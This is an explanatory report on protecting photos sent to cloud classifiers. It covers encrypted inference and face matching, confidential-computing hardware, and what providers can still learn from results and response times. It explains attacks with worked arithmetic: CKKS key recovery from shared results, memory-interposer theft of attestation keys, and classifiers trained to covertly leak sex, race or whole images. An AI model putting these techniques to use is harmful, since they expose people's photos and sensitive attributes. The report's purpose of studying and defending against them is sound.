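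This method uses split inference with encrypted features, so the provider has nothing to rebuild the photo from. Classifying one picture takes 16.9 seconds and 10.5 megabytes of traffic, which a 50-megabit connection transfers in under two seconds. The networks kept between 95% and 99% of their original accuracy, depending on the task. The provider can choose how many layers to keep private, but each private layer adds time, and each frozen layer limits how well the network can adapt to a new task.

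PRICE encrypts even less. A user sends a photo to a nearby edge machine, such as a hospital's gateway, which computes the photo's features without encryption and then encrypts them. The cloud computes only the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues found the same accuracy with and without encryption on five image collections, including ImageNet and a new set of Australian landmarks. None of the five contains faces chosen for identification.

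The edge machine sees the photo and holds the decryption key, so its operator has to be trustworthy. That may be reasonable for a hospital's own patients. For the woman with the birthday photo, an edge machine run by her phone company would be another provider that could see the picture. The last layer is also so small that she hardly needs the cloud to run it. Classifying 530 people from 512 features takes about 271,000 multiplications, which a phone can do almost instantly. Encryption at this stage mainly protects the provider's weights.

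Another option is to encrypt the model instead of the picture. In *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the provider encrypts the most important parts of its network and sends the whole network to the user, who runs it on unencrypted pictures. The user hides the intermediate results with random factors before asking the provider to decrypt them. Encrypting only those parts cut time and memory by up to 97% compared with encrypting the whole network. However, the user can read most of the parameters, which would be a poor choice if the network had been trained on other people's faces.

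### Searching an encrypted face database

Comparing face embeddings takes far less computation than running a network. *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) showed this for encrypted embeddings, with accuracy close to that of an unencrypted comparison. The 2025 system HyDia extended the approach to large databases, and De Micheli and colleagues have since made it faster.

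The user's device computes the embedding, encrypts it and sends it to the server, which holds an encrypted database. The server has to multiply the database, a large table of numbers, by the embedding. It does this along the table's diagonals. Take the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the embedding (5, 6):

- The main diagonal is (1, 4). Multiplying it slot by slot with (5, 6) gives (5, 24).
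- The other diagonal is (2, 3). Multiplying it with the rotated embedding (6, 5) gives (12, 15).
- The sum is (17, 39), which is the correct similarity score for each row.

An embedding of 512 numbers would need 511 different rotations, each with its own key. De Micheli and colleagues instead build these rotations from small and large steps. For example, 15 small steps and 31 large ones can produce every rotation, so 46 keys are enough. Their method cut the number of keys by 91% and saved the user's device about 14 gigabytes of memory. For a database of a million faces, the server's memory use fell from over 33 gigabytes to 11.

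The server then compares each score with the threshold using another polynomial. Because a polynomial can't jump from 0 to 1, the result can be wrong for scores very close to the threshold. Finally, the device decrypts either a yes-or-no answer on whether the person is in the database or a list of matching entries.

De Micheli and colleagues search a database of faces in under a second on one graphics card, though they give the limit as 65,536 faces in one place and 32,768 in another. With up to eight cards, the limit rises to 524,288. They mention that the company CryptoLab advertises searches of tens of millions of encrypted faces in milliseconds, but they found only product and press material supporting the claim.

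These searches are fast enough for a photo filter, but whoever holds the decryption key can decrypt the whole database. If the uploader held it, she could read every registered person's embedding, and if the provider held it, the encryption would be pointless. If only the uploader could decrypt the verdict, the service would also have to trust her to report it truthfully. Splitting the key between the provider and another organisation would solve this but, like PrivEdge, would assume that the two don't collude. Encrypted matching is better suited to an organisation that owns both the cameras and the database and wants to rent computing power, such as a company that unlocks its doors by face recognition.

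### Running the whole face network under encryption

HyDia computes the embedding on the device, so the device needs a copy of the face network, and a dishonest user can cheat in the same way as in Pura. CryptoFace removes the need for that copy by having the server run the network on the encrypted photo. Ke and colleagues report that it takes 1,364 to 1,446 seconds (23 to 24 minutes) per pair of images on a large Amazon server. Running the network takes most of that time. The main test was deciding whether two pictures show the same person, and a small additional test searched 128 faces.

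Those times come from ordinary processors. Ke and colleagues' accelerator ran ResNet-20 about 80 times faster than one CPU core, but CryptoFace ran on a machine with dozens of cores, so the speedup for faces would be smaller. Nobody seems to have published a full encrypted face search that starts from the photo and runs on an accelerator.

### Apple's Enhanced Visual Search

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, introduced in 2024, is an encrypted image search that already runs on a large number of phones. It lets people find photos in their library by the name of a landmark. The phone looks for a region of the photo that may show a landmark and computes an embedding of it. It rounds the embedding to 8-bit numbers, encrypts it and sends it to Apple's server, which compares it with a database of landmarks. The phone decrypts the candidates and picks the best one.

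Searching the whole database for every request would take too much computation, so Apple divides it into groups of similar landmarks. The phone finds the closest group and names it in the request. Because the group would reveal roughly what is in the photo, phones also send fake requests, and a relay run by another company hides their internet addresses. De Micheli and colleagues describe Wally, a research system that likewise combines homomorphic encryption with differential privacy to serve many users at once.

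Apple's feature shows that encrypted matching can work at the scale of a consumer service. But it avoids the hard parts of a face filter. Its database contains public landmarks, which the server can store in readable form, the phone runs the neural network, and only the phone's owner receives the answer. Apple still drew criticism because it switched the feature on by default, and many users learned only later that their phones were sending data derived from their photos.

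### Handwriting beyond digits

Research on encrypted handwriting has mostly been limited to digits. *Volley Revolver* (Chiang, 2022) runs a neural network on encrypted images of single handwritten digits. MNIST, also a set of handwritten digits, is the only handwriting among the five collections in PRICE. Biometrics researchers have compared encrypted signatures, but they used pen movements recorded on a tablet, which a photo doesn't contain. None of the systems described here identifies who wrote a line of text.

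It is mathematically possible for a single provider to identify a writer from an encrypted image of handwriting. Averaging the scores of a line's patches takes little computation under encryption, and because the patches all come from one user and share a key, the provider could pack many of them into one run. However, the networks that identify writers are larger than ResNet-20, and no experiment has measured how much accuracy they would lose with polynomial activations.

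### If the provider computes something else

Homomorphic encryption hides the picture from the provider, but it doesn't show that the provider ran the agreed model. A provider could save money by running a smaller network. Li and colleagues set this aside, arguing that deviating would only make the service fail and benefit nobody.

Encryption keeps the image private only if the provider never learns the classifier's answer. If the phone reports the answer so that the provider can block the photo, the provider could replace "does this show a registered person?" with "does this show a man with a beard?" and learn one fact of its choice from each upload.

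One defence is for the user to mix in test pictures whose correct answers they already know, which the provider can't tell apart from real queries. If half of the pictures are tests, a provider that swaps the model for one picture at random has a 50% chance of hitting a test. The user will notice only if the other model gives a different answer on that picture.

A mathematical check can do better. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Computation for CNN Inference with Untrusted Clouds*, designed one for a network's convolutional layers, in which the phone hides the picture under random masks instead of encrypting it. Suppose the weights are again the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the masked input is (5, 6). The correct result is (17, 39). The phone secretly picks random numbers, say 7 and 3, and combines the rows of weights in advance:

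7 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (16, 26)

It then checks that 7 × 17 + 3 × 39 equals 16 × 5 + 26 × 6. Both are 236. If the provider had returned (17, 40), the left side would be 239. A provider that doesn't know the random numbers can pass the check with a wrong result only by luck, which is very unlikely if the numbers are drawn from a large enough range.

Checking the result takes the phone much less work than computing it, but the phone needs the weights, so the provider can't keep its model secret. The privacy argument is weaker than for homomorphic encryption. Lu and colleagues count how many masks the provider would have to guess, but that count doesn't rule out attacks that avoid guessing, like those on scrambled images.

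A provider that wants to keep its weights secret could attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed computation on the encrypted data. These proofs still take a lot of computation. In 2024, researchers at Zama needed almost 20 minutes on a large server to prove that a single bootstrap was computed correctly, in a scheme that encrypts much less data at a time than CKKS.

### When a shared answer reveals the key

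Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that CKKS can be insecure against an honest-but-curious provider if the user shares decrypted results. The toy scheme shows why. The provider holds the pair 358,543 and 142,068. If the phone tells it that the decrypted value was exactly 700,006, the provider knows that

358,543 × s = 142,068 − 700,006, or 442,062 after wrapping round

The only key that satisfies this equation is s = 1,234, so the provider can now decrypt every photo this phone has sent. Real CKKS keys are longer, but a ciphertext contains enough numbers to solve for the whole key. Li and Micciancio recovered keys from several widely used software libraries.

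The weakness comes from the 6 at the end, the error that normally protects the key. Schemes that compute exactly remove it by rounding and return 700, so the provider is left with an equation it can't solve. CKKS returns the error as part of the answer. The attack fails if the answer never leaves the phone, so a service that only labels a user's own photos is safe from it. A photo filter that has to report its result is more exposed, as is a user who posts the exact scores online or sends them to customer support.

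The fix is for the phone to add enough fresh random noise to the decrypted answer to hide the original error before sharing the result. In 2024, another team recovered keys from software that had based the amount of noise on the error in typical computations, when the actual computation produced a different error. Adding enough noise for the worst case prevents this but makes the answer less precise. In the ResNet-20 test of Ke and colleagues, the final scores were already off by up to about 0.012, so heavy noise could change the result when two classes have nearly equal scores. Sharing only the name of the winning class reveals far less than sharing its score, although the usual security proof for CKKS doesn't cover that case either.

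## Can protected hardware keep the provider from reading the image?

Homomorphic encryption keeps a photo unreadable throughout the computation, but CryptoFace needed more than 20 minutes to compare two faces that way. Most services instead run on ordinary fast hardware and promise not to keep the photo, or not to keep it for long. Google promises this for immediate Cloud Vision requests. Companies that host AI models offer a similar promise called *zero data retention* (ZDR), which means they don't routinely store a request or its answer after processing. Customers can't look inside the server to check, but in 2026 a security team found an indirect way to test such promises.

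### Two million prompts with bait

From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as AWS keys, hostnames, web addresses and passwords (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*). The keys belonged to empty AWS accounts. If somebody tried to use a key, the team knew that a person or program had read the prompt, and which prompt it was.

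*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen and zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings were ignored. Moore wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), none of the providers knew about the breach until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tested some of the planted keys within hours.

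Some prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that passes each request to the cheapest seller, who can read and keep the prompts by turning on logging. The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". MiniMax, an AI company, later said its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them. It has turned this off on the routes where it confirmed the problem.

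Many of the affected requests went through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to a large pool of companies that run AI models. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's access point for one model) and notified the customers who might be affected. It is also adapting the bait method so that it can keep testing.

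The test used text as bait and included no pictures. A thief who copies whole requests would also get any attached photos, but their owners would be less likely to find out, because a photo of a person can be added to a gallery of faces without setting off an alarm, while logging in with a stolen key exposes the thief. The test could therefore detect only readers who acted on the bait, and it gives no leak rate for image services such as Rekognition.

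### One photo in a sealed machine

*Confidential computing* aims to replace the provider's promise with a technical barrier. The server still decrypts the photo, but only inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read. In a data centre, the TEE is usually a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete simulated computer that runs on a physical server shared with other software.

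*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a typical set-up from the AI company Cohere. The main processor uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP protection feature, and Nvidia graphics chips run in a matching confidential mode. Most earlier systems protected only the main processor, which does little for a neural network that runs on a graphics chip.

The sister's birthday photo would go through such a machine as follows.

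The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to the memory modules, using a key that it generates and that never leaves the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a *fingerprint* of the machine's software, a short number that changes completely if a single byte of the software changes. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip maker vouches for. The signed statement is called an *attestation*.

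The phone verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. It should also check that the statement is fresh, the chip has its security updates and debugging mode is off. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

The phone and the virtual machine now need a shared session key that the provider can't learn, although the provider carries all their messages. In a toy version, both sides start from the number 5 and keep only remainders after dividing by 23. The virtual machine picks the secret 3, computes 5³ = 125, and sends the remainder, 10. The phone picks the secret 7, computes 5⁷ = 78,125, and sends the remainder, 17. Then the phone computes 10⁷ and the virtual machine computes 17³, and both get the remainder 14, which is their shared key. The provider has seen 10 and 17 but needs one of the secrets to get 14. With numbers this small it could try every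 possible secret, so real systems use far larger ones.

The provider could still secretly replace the 10 with its own number, so that the phone would share a key with the provider instead. To prevent this, the virtual machine includes the 10 in the signed attestation. The phone can then verify that it shares the session key only with the attested software.

The phone encrypts the photo with the session key and sends it to the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the photo, passes it to the graphics chip over an encrypted connection, runs the classifier and encrypts the answer for the phone. The provider's other machines handle only ciphertext.

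If the chip works perfectly, protected hardware comes close to meeting Lindell's definition of privacy, since a simulator could fake the encrypted messages without the photo. But that privacy depends on a manufactured product working as intended, whereas PrivEdge depends on two organisations not colluding and homomorphic encryption depends on a mathematical problem staying hard.

### Who can check the code

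Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to read the software to check that it is harmless. The four systems below differ in who can read it and in which images they cover.

| System | Who can check the code | Which pictures it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Outside researchers, who can download the server software | Pictures in Apple Intelligence requests that the phone can't handle itself |
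| Google's Private AI Compute | An outside security firm reviewed it in 2025 | Depends on the feature; early ones summarised recordings and suggested information |
| Meta's Private Processing for AI glasses | Meta records every production image of the software in a public ledger | Probably what the camera sees, when a protected feature needs it |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | OpenAI describes it as independently verifiable | Business customers' prompts, with no stated rule for pictures |

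Judging by Apple's own description, Private Cloud Compute, which began in 2024, goes furthest in opening its software to outsiders. Apple publishes the software for every production server and records its fingerprint in a log that it can add to but not edit. An iPhone won't send a request to a server whose fingerprint isn't in the log. Researchers can run the published software on a Mac, and Apple pays them for finding flaws. The servers use Apple's own chips and keep nothing from a request after answering it.

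Google opened Private AI Compute in November 2025. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and concluded that Google had done a good job of limiting the risk of exposure, unless the company as a whole decided to expose the data. That exception matters because the honest-but-curious provider may be the whole company. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced that the system would gain a lasting memory that works across a user's devices, so it would hold personal data for much longer than one request.

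Meta's system is the most relevant to faces because the camera on its glasses points at other people. Pogorelec reports in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) that the glasses check the server's hardware credentials and software against the public ledger and refuse to connect if the check fails. Another company relays the traffic, and temporary credentials keep Meta from linking a request directly to an account. Meta stores data for later use only in encrypted form, and the user's device supplies the key when a feature needs the data.

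The announced uses include long-term recall, which lets the wearer ask about earlier conversations and moments. Private Processing protects the wearer's records from Meta. A stranger who walks past the glasses gets the same protection from Meta's staff, but has no key and no control over what the wearer searches for. Meta's protections also vary by product. Its Incognito Chat uses Private Processing too but accepts only text, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026).

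OpenAI's version is the newest. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company began a pilot with a small group of business customers in November, with no date for general release. A companion system checks requests for abuse without storing customers' data.

### When the chip works but the software fails

The bait test also caught a provider that sells confidential computing. Phala was apparently one of the three companies that OpenRouter dropped (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). It sells only protected inference, but the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Miller thinks the hardware would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

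An attestation check can detect a server in bypass mode, but only if someone runs the check and acts on the result. A customer who uses the service through a reseller depends on the reseller to do both.

Another provider, NEAR AI, had the protection on, but between 6 and 8 November an attacker ran malicious code inside its protected machines. NEAR AI used SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and had never set a password on one of its administrative functions. A second flaw let outside requests reach that function. The chip had correctly certified the software that contained these flaws. Volunteers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had pointed out the missing password in August but had not found how outside requests could reach the function.

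In a third case, Venice, a reseller of protected models, left the session key for encrypting the answer unencrypted, and its own server replaced that key on every request. In the toy example, the provider would replace the phone's 17 with its own number before the answer comes back. An insider at Venice, or somebody who broke into its servers, could have read the answers, which in a photo filter would be the names of the people in the pictures. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

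Professional audits help, but Miller knows of only one, from 2025, that covers the software behind these three services. Meta hired auditors before launching protected AI features in WhatsApp. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that broke the privacy model, all since fixed. The auditors warn in particular about *unmeasured inputs*, data that affects the software but isn't part of its fingerprint. A provider could change such an input, and the phone would still receive the same fingerprint.

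### Tapping the memory wires

A provider also has physical access to its servers. It can open one and plug an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. Academic researchers published three attacks of this type in 2025:

| Attack | Target | Cost of the equipment | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Readable data from Intel's protected memory; on AMD, a valid fingerprint for a tampered virtual machine |
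| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation keys; signing keys from software inside AMD's protected machines |

The attacks exploit a tradeoff in how the chips encrypt memory. To protect hundreds of gigabytes without slowing the server much, Intel and AMD use encryption that always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. The chips also don't check whether the ciphertext they read is the latest version. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can capture old ciphertext and replay it elsewhere.

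WireTap and TEE.fail record the ciphertext as it passes. Their main target is the key that signs attestations, and the signature formula shows why a small leak is enough to find it. To sign a message h with secret key d, the chip's software picks a one-time secret k and computes

s = (h + r × d) / k

where r is a public number and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed modulus. Anyone who learns k can solve for the key:

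d = (s × k − h) / r

An attacker who learns k, the one-time secret number used to make a signature, can compute the secret key. For example, suppose the modulus is 101, h = 20, r = 7, the signature s = 41, and the attacker discovers that k was 5. Multiplying s by k gives 205, which is 3 modulo 101. Subtracting h gives −17, or 84 modulo 101, and dividing by r gives the secret key, 12. The attacker can discover k because the signing software processes it a few bits at a time and writes intermediate results to encrypted memory. By spotting repeated ciphertexts, the attacker can tell which results occurred and so work out the bits of k.

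A provider with the signing key could run its service on an unprotected machine and sign an attestation for the approved software. The phone's checks would all succeed, and the phone would encrypt the birthday photo with a key the provider knows. TEE.fail shows that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential mode, because a forged attestation for the main processor can make an unprotected workload look protected.

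These attacks take skill, physical access and control of the server's operating system. The company that owns the data centre has all the access it needs. A stranger on the internet can't carry them out, and a single rogue employee would struggle to do so unnoticed in a well-run data centre.

Intel and AMD replied that their protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind, and they planned no fix for existing chips. Cohere's claim that nobody, including the cloud provider, can see customer data is therefore stronger than what the chip makers claim. Google also relies on AMD's protection. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first confidential AI chip, announced in November 2026, depends on AMD processors in the same server.

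To guard against physical access, Apple photographs server components in high resolution before installation, seals the servers, fits a tamper switch and has an outside observer watch parts of the process. Those controls apply to servers that Apple builds, but Saleem (2026) reported in *Apple Quietly Surrenders To A Compromise On The New Siri* that the new Siri would rely on encryption in Nvidia's chips inside Google's data centres.

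The honest-but-curious assumption excludes a provider that forges an attestation or redirects memory, because breaking the rules makes it malicious. A provider recording traffic on its own memory wires is closer to the curiosity the assumption allows, although the published attacks also interfered with the operating system. Hardware protection is most convincing when the provider wants to keep its word and needs to control its employees and contractors.

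A phone also relies on the chip maker to stop certifying chips with known security flaws. In 2022, the SGX.Fail project found that vulnerable Intel machines still passed as trusted months after the flaws became public, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

### Speed, and the comparison that matters

Confidential computing is fast because the chip runs ordinary software on unencrypted data. Phala's researchers tested Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries, and almost none for the largest models. Phala sells confidential computing, so it has an interest in reporting a low figure. Most of the delay came from encrypting data sent between the main processor and the graphics chip. A small image classifier may slow down by a larger percentage because moving the picture is a bigger share of its work. Cohere doesn't charge extra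 for the protected version of its service.

On protected hardware, a photo filter could run the same network as an unprotected service, with its exact activations and without a second organisation. Registered people could check the machine's software before sending it their reconstructors or face embeddings. This check, called attestation, would also show that the provider ran the agreed filter, which homomorphic encryption doesn't.

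Privacy groups object to using this hardware where people already have the stronger protection of end-to-end encryption. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether protected hardware solves the problem when AI features run on a company's server. They are less concerned about features that run entirely on the phone. End-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company can't read a message, and a server that decrypts the message to process it weakens that guarantee.

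*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post whose author also wrote an American Civil Liberties Union article on the subject, describes the promises of confidential cloud computing as resting on "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta. It advises people who want AI in their chats to run it on their own devices. The memory attacks support that view, because the company that runs the service is best placed to carry them out.

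Even imperfect protected hardware improves privacy for a photo that would otherwise go to an ordinary classifier, where the provider can read everything. To read the photo, the provider would have to modify its servers or exploit a software flaw, which takes effort and may leave evidence. But if someone sends a photo in an encrypted chat and an AI feature then uploads it to a protected server, the upload makes the photo less private.

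## What does the provider still learn from the result and the traffic?

Even if a service hides the sister's photo and every intermediate value computed from it, the provider usually still receives the classifier's answer because it has to act on it. For example, a shop that checks a customer's age needs the result before it sells the wine. From the traffic, the provider also learns who sent a request, when, from which address and how long the answer took. A provider that trains the classifier itself can make the answer and the traffic reveal more than the user expects.

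### Two answers in one score

*Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) shows how a provider can train a classifier so that its scores answer the agreed question and also encode some other fact about the person in the picture. Users in this setting run the classifier on their own phones or under encryption, and release only the scores.

The simplest version mixes two yes-or-no answers. Say the provider advertises a smile detector but also wants to know whether the person is a man. It trains one classifier for each question, rounds each answer to 0 or 1, and adds them with unequal weights:

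score = 0.8 × smiling + 0.2 × male

| Person in the picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Woman, not smiling | 0 |
| Man, not smiling | 0.2 |
| Woman, smiling | 0.8 |
| Man, smiling | 1 |

Anyone who applies the usual threshold of 0.5 gets the right answer about the smile, and 0.8 looks like a less certain yes than 1. The provider knows the weights, so it can work out both smile and gender from the score. With equal weights, it couldn't tell a smiling woman from a serious man, because both would score 0.5.

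Malekzadeh and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which the two attributes were unrelated. A single simple classifier lost a percentage point of accuracy on the stated question for every point it gained on the hidden attribute. A mixture of two such classifiers got both attributes right every time.

The method also works with more classes, as long as the hidden attribute has no more possible values than the classifier has classes. But a user who can inspect the program may notice that it contains two classifiers.

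### Hiding an attribute in the confidence

A less conspicuous version uses one ordinary network and hides the attribute in how confident the scores are. *Entropy* measures how undecided a list of scores is. For two scores, p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

In a smile classifier, the scores [0.95, 0.05] and [0.75, 0.25] give the same class, but their entropies are 0.29 and 0.81 bits. If the provider has trained the network to produce low-entropy scores for women and high-entropy scores for men, it can infer a person's sex by checking whether the entropy is above a threshold such as 0.5 bits. The user still gets the right answer about the smile because the highest-scoring class stays the same.

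To train such a network, the provider minimises

L = β₁ × (−log ŷ꜀) + β₂ × k × H(ŷ)

where ŷ is the list of scores and ŷ꜀ is the score of the correct class. The first term is the usual training objective for a classifier, which shrinks as the correct class scores higher. In the other term, k is +1 for pictures without the hidden attribute and −1 for pictures with it, so training lowers the entropy for women and raises it for men. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much each goal counts.

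This works only for yes-or-no attributes. For attributes with more values, such as age groups, the provider trains a small second network alongside the classifier and keeps it to decode the attribute from the scores.

### How well it worked on faces

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested both training methods on CelebA and on UTKFace, a collection of 23,705 faces labelled with age, gender and race. The table shows smile detectors trained on CelebA with the decoder network, where the user releases *raw scores*, the numbers a network produces before converting them into probabilities. An ordinary smile detector was right 92.2% of the time.

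| Hidden attribute | Guessed from an ordinary smile detector's scores | Guessed from the curious detector's scores | Classifier trained only for that attribute | Curious detector's accuracy on smiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 68.2% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 92.4% |
| Mouth open | 79.6% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 91.8% |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0% | 88.6% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 92.2% |

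The curious detectors revealed the hidden attribute almost as reliably as a classifier built for that purpose, with no real loss of quality in the advertised service. An ordinary detector's scores revealed little, because about two-thirds of the people in the training pictures are women, so always guessing "woman" would do about as well as the 68.2% in the table.

When users released probabilities instead of raw scores, the decoder method worked less well, but the entropy method still reached 96.0% on sex and 91.6% on smiles.

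On UTKFace, a classifier that sorted people into three age groups also revealed which of three race groups they belonged to. The provider got race right 83.4% of the time from its raw scores, compared with 56.4% from an ordinary age classifier. Both classifiers were about 81% accurate on age. With two age groups and five race groups, the provider got race right 72.5% of the time from raw scores, compared with 44.7% from an ordinary classifier. The 72.5% fell to 53.8% when the provider saw probabilities instead of raw scores.

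The provider has to choose the hidden attribute before training. To learn a different one later, it has to train and distribute a new model.

### Why users would struggle to notice

Users can't find the hidden attribute by reading the model's parameters, since the network has an ordinary design and ordinary accuracy. High entropy in the output scores is one possible clue. In the test with three age and three race groups, the scores averaged 0.48 bits for an ordinary classifier and 0.63 for a curious one. But the provider can add a penalty for high entropy to the training objective. This lowered the curious classifier's average to 0.28 bits, below the ordinary classifier's, and the provider could still infer race from the raw scores 81.4% of the time.

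Users could also try to remove the hidden signal by *pruning* the network, which means setting its smallest parameters to zero. Pruning up to half of the parameters left much of the signal in place, and pruning more also hurt performance on the stated task. Training a new network to imitate the provider's doesn't remove the signal either. In one test, the provider could tell a person's sex from the copy's scores 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% from the original's.

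The direct test is to run the classifier on pictures with known attributes and check whether the scores reveal any of them. But the tester has to guess which attribute to look for and needs pictures labelled with it, and most such data belongs to the companies under suspicion. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators could run such tests.

Two of the same researchers later went beyond single attributes. In *Vicious Classifiers*, Malekzadeh and Gündüz (2022) trained a classifier together with a decoder that rebuilds the whole input picture from the scores. On six image collections, including CelebA, the decoder could approximately rebuild a picture from the output of a single query. Combining good reconstructions with an accurate classifier was harder when users released probabilities, especially with fewer than ten classes or attributes. Malekzadeh and Gündüz also propose a test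 that doesn't require guessing the hidden purpose. A model trained only for its stated task should be close to the best possible solution for it, so a model unexpectedly far from that solution is suspicious. The test needs only a small set of pictures labelled for the stated task.

### Does this provider still count as honest-but-curious?

Malekzadeh and colleagues use the usual definition of an honest-but-curious party. Their provider fits it because everyone follows the protocol, in which the user runs the provider's classifier and releases the scores.

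Lindell's definition of privacy doesn't rule out the attack either, because it lets the provider learn anything that its agreed output reveals. Here that output includes the hidden attribute, so even a perfectly secure protocol would reveal it to the provider.

The term "honest-but-curious" is a stretch for this provider because of what it does before the protocol starts. An ordinary honest-but-curious provider studies whatever information reaches it, while this one has designed the model so that more information reaches it. If its contract promises only a smile detector, it has broken the contract. The paper's abstract refers to "malicious" providers. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses that word for a provider that tampers with a model before release and then runs it faithfully.

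A guarantee against honest-but-curious providers therefore gives little assurance about models that the provider trained itself. Attestation has the same gap because it can prove that a server ran the agreed model but not what else the model learned to do. PrivEdge avoids this problem because each registered person trains their own reconstructor.

### What the filter's verdict reveals

PrivEdge gives the provider either a registered person's name or "unknown", and the provider uses this result to decide whether to block the picture. If the sister uploads the birthday photo, the provider learns that she has a picture of her brother, even though nobody will publish it.

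With 500 registered people there are 501 possible verdicts, including "unknown", so a verdict carries at most log₂(501), or about 9 bits, on average. The face crop takes up 393,216 bits, so the provider can't rebuild it from the verdict. In practice the average is much lower. If 99 of every 100 uploads come back as "unknown" and the rest are spread evenly over the 500 people, the average is about 0.17 bits.

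But the few verdicts that name someone are the sensitive ones. Over a year, they would show who has pictures of whom and when each person tried to post them. A verdict that names the uploader shows the provider that she posts pictures of herself, which it can see anyway once they are public. A false match adds to the record a relationship that doesn't exist, and the provider can't check it without seeing the picture.

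The provider could also use the filter to look for particular people. PrivEdge lets new users join at any time, so the provider could invent a user and train a reconstructor on public photographs of a journalist. Whenever anyone uploaded a picture of the journalist, the filter would probably return the invented user's name. Shamsabadi and colleagues consider users who collude with the provider, but under their guarantee such a user can still learn which pictures the filter assigns to them. To prevent this, the service would have to check that each new user is the person in their training pictures. That is difficult in PrivEdge because those pictures never leave the user's device.

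### Who should receive the verdict?

Someone has to act on the verdict, but that person or organisation doesn't have to be told the name.

| Who receives what | What they learn | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The provider gets the name | Who has pictures of whom | It can map its users' relationships |
| The provider gets only "block" or "publish" | That the uploader has a picture of some registered person | Nobody can explain a wrong block |
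| The registered person gets a notice | That somebody tried to post their picture, and perhaps who | A false match tells them about a stranger's upload |
| Only the uploader gets the verdict | That the person in the picture has registered | The service has to trust her to obey it |

PrivEdge might do better to give the provider only "block" or "publish" and send the name to the regulator, which could handle complaints. The final garbled circuit could give each server a different output. The circuit would also need the uploader's user number, in shares, to avoid blocking pictures of the uploader. This requires no new trust, since PrivEdge already relies on the regulator not to collude with the provider. The regulator shouldn't learn which account the picture came from, so the phone could encrypt the regulator's share and send it through the provider.

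The provider would still learn one bit per upload, which is whether the picture passed, because it publishes only the pictures that pass. That bit could reveal more if few people have registered or the uploader has few friends on the service.

### What the response time reveals

Tian and colleagues showed that a provider can learn about a picture without seeing any output. They studied *multi-exit networks*, which save time by stopping early on easy pictures. After certain layers, the network makes a provisional prediction. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, the network returns that prediction and skips the remaining layers, so a fast response means an early exit.

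The attacker chooses one exit and a type of person to detect. Training gives the network high confidence at that exit on pictures of such people and low confidence on pictures of everyone else. Training does the reverse at earlier exits, so that the targeted pictures don't exit too soon. The provider then runs the model as promised, perhaps inside protected hardware, and measures only how long each answer takes.

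In one test, the network's official task was to identify which of 50 people a picture showed. The attackers wanted to find pictures of white men, who made up 14.5% of the test. When the response time indicated the chosen exit, the picture showed a white man about 96% of the time, and the attack found 79% of all pictures of white men. A simple attack on a clean network's exits was right only 36% of the time and found 16% of them. The attackers' network was 93.9% accurate on the official task, compared with 91.8% for the clean network, so customers would see no loss of accuracy.

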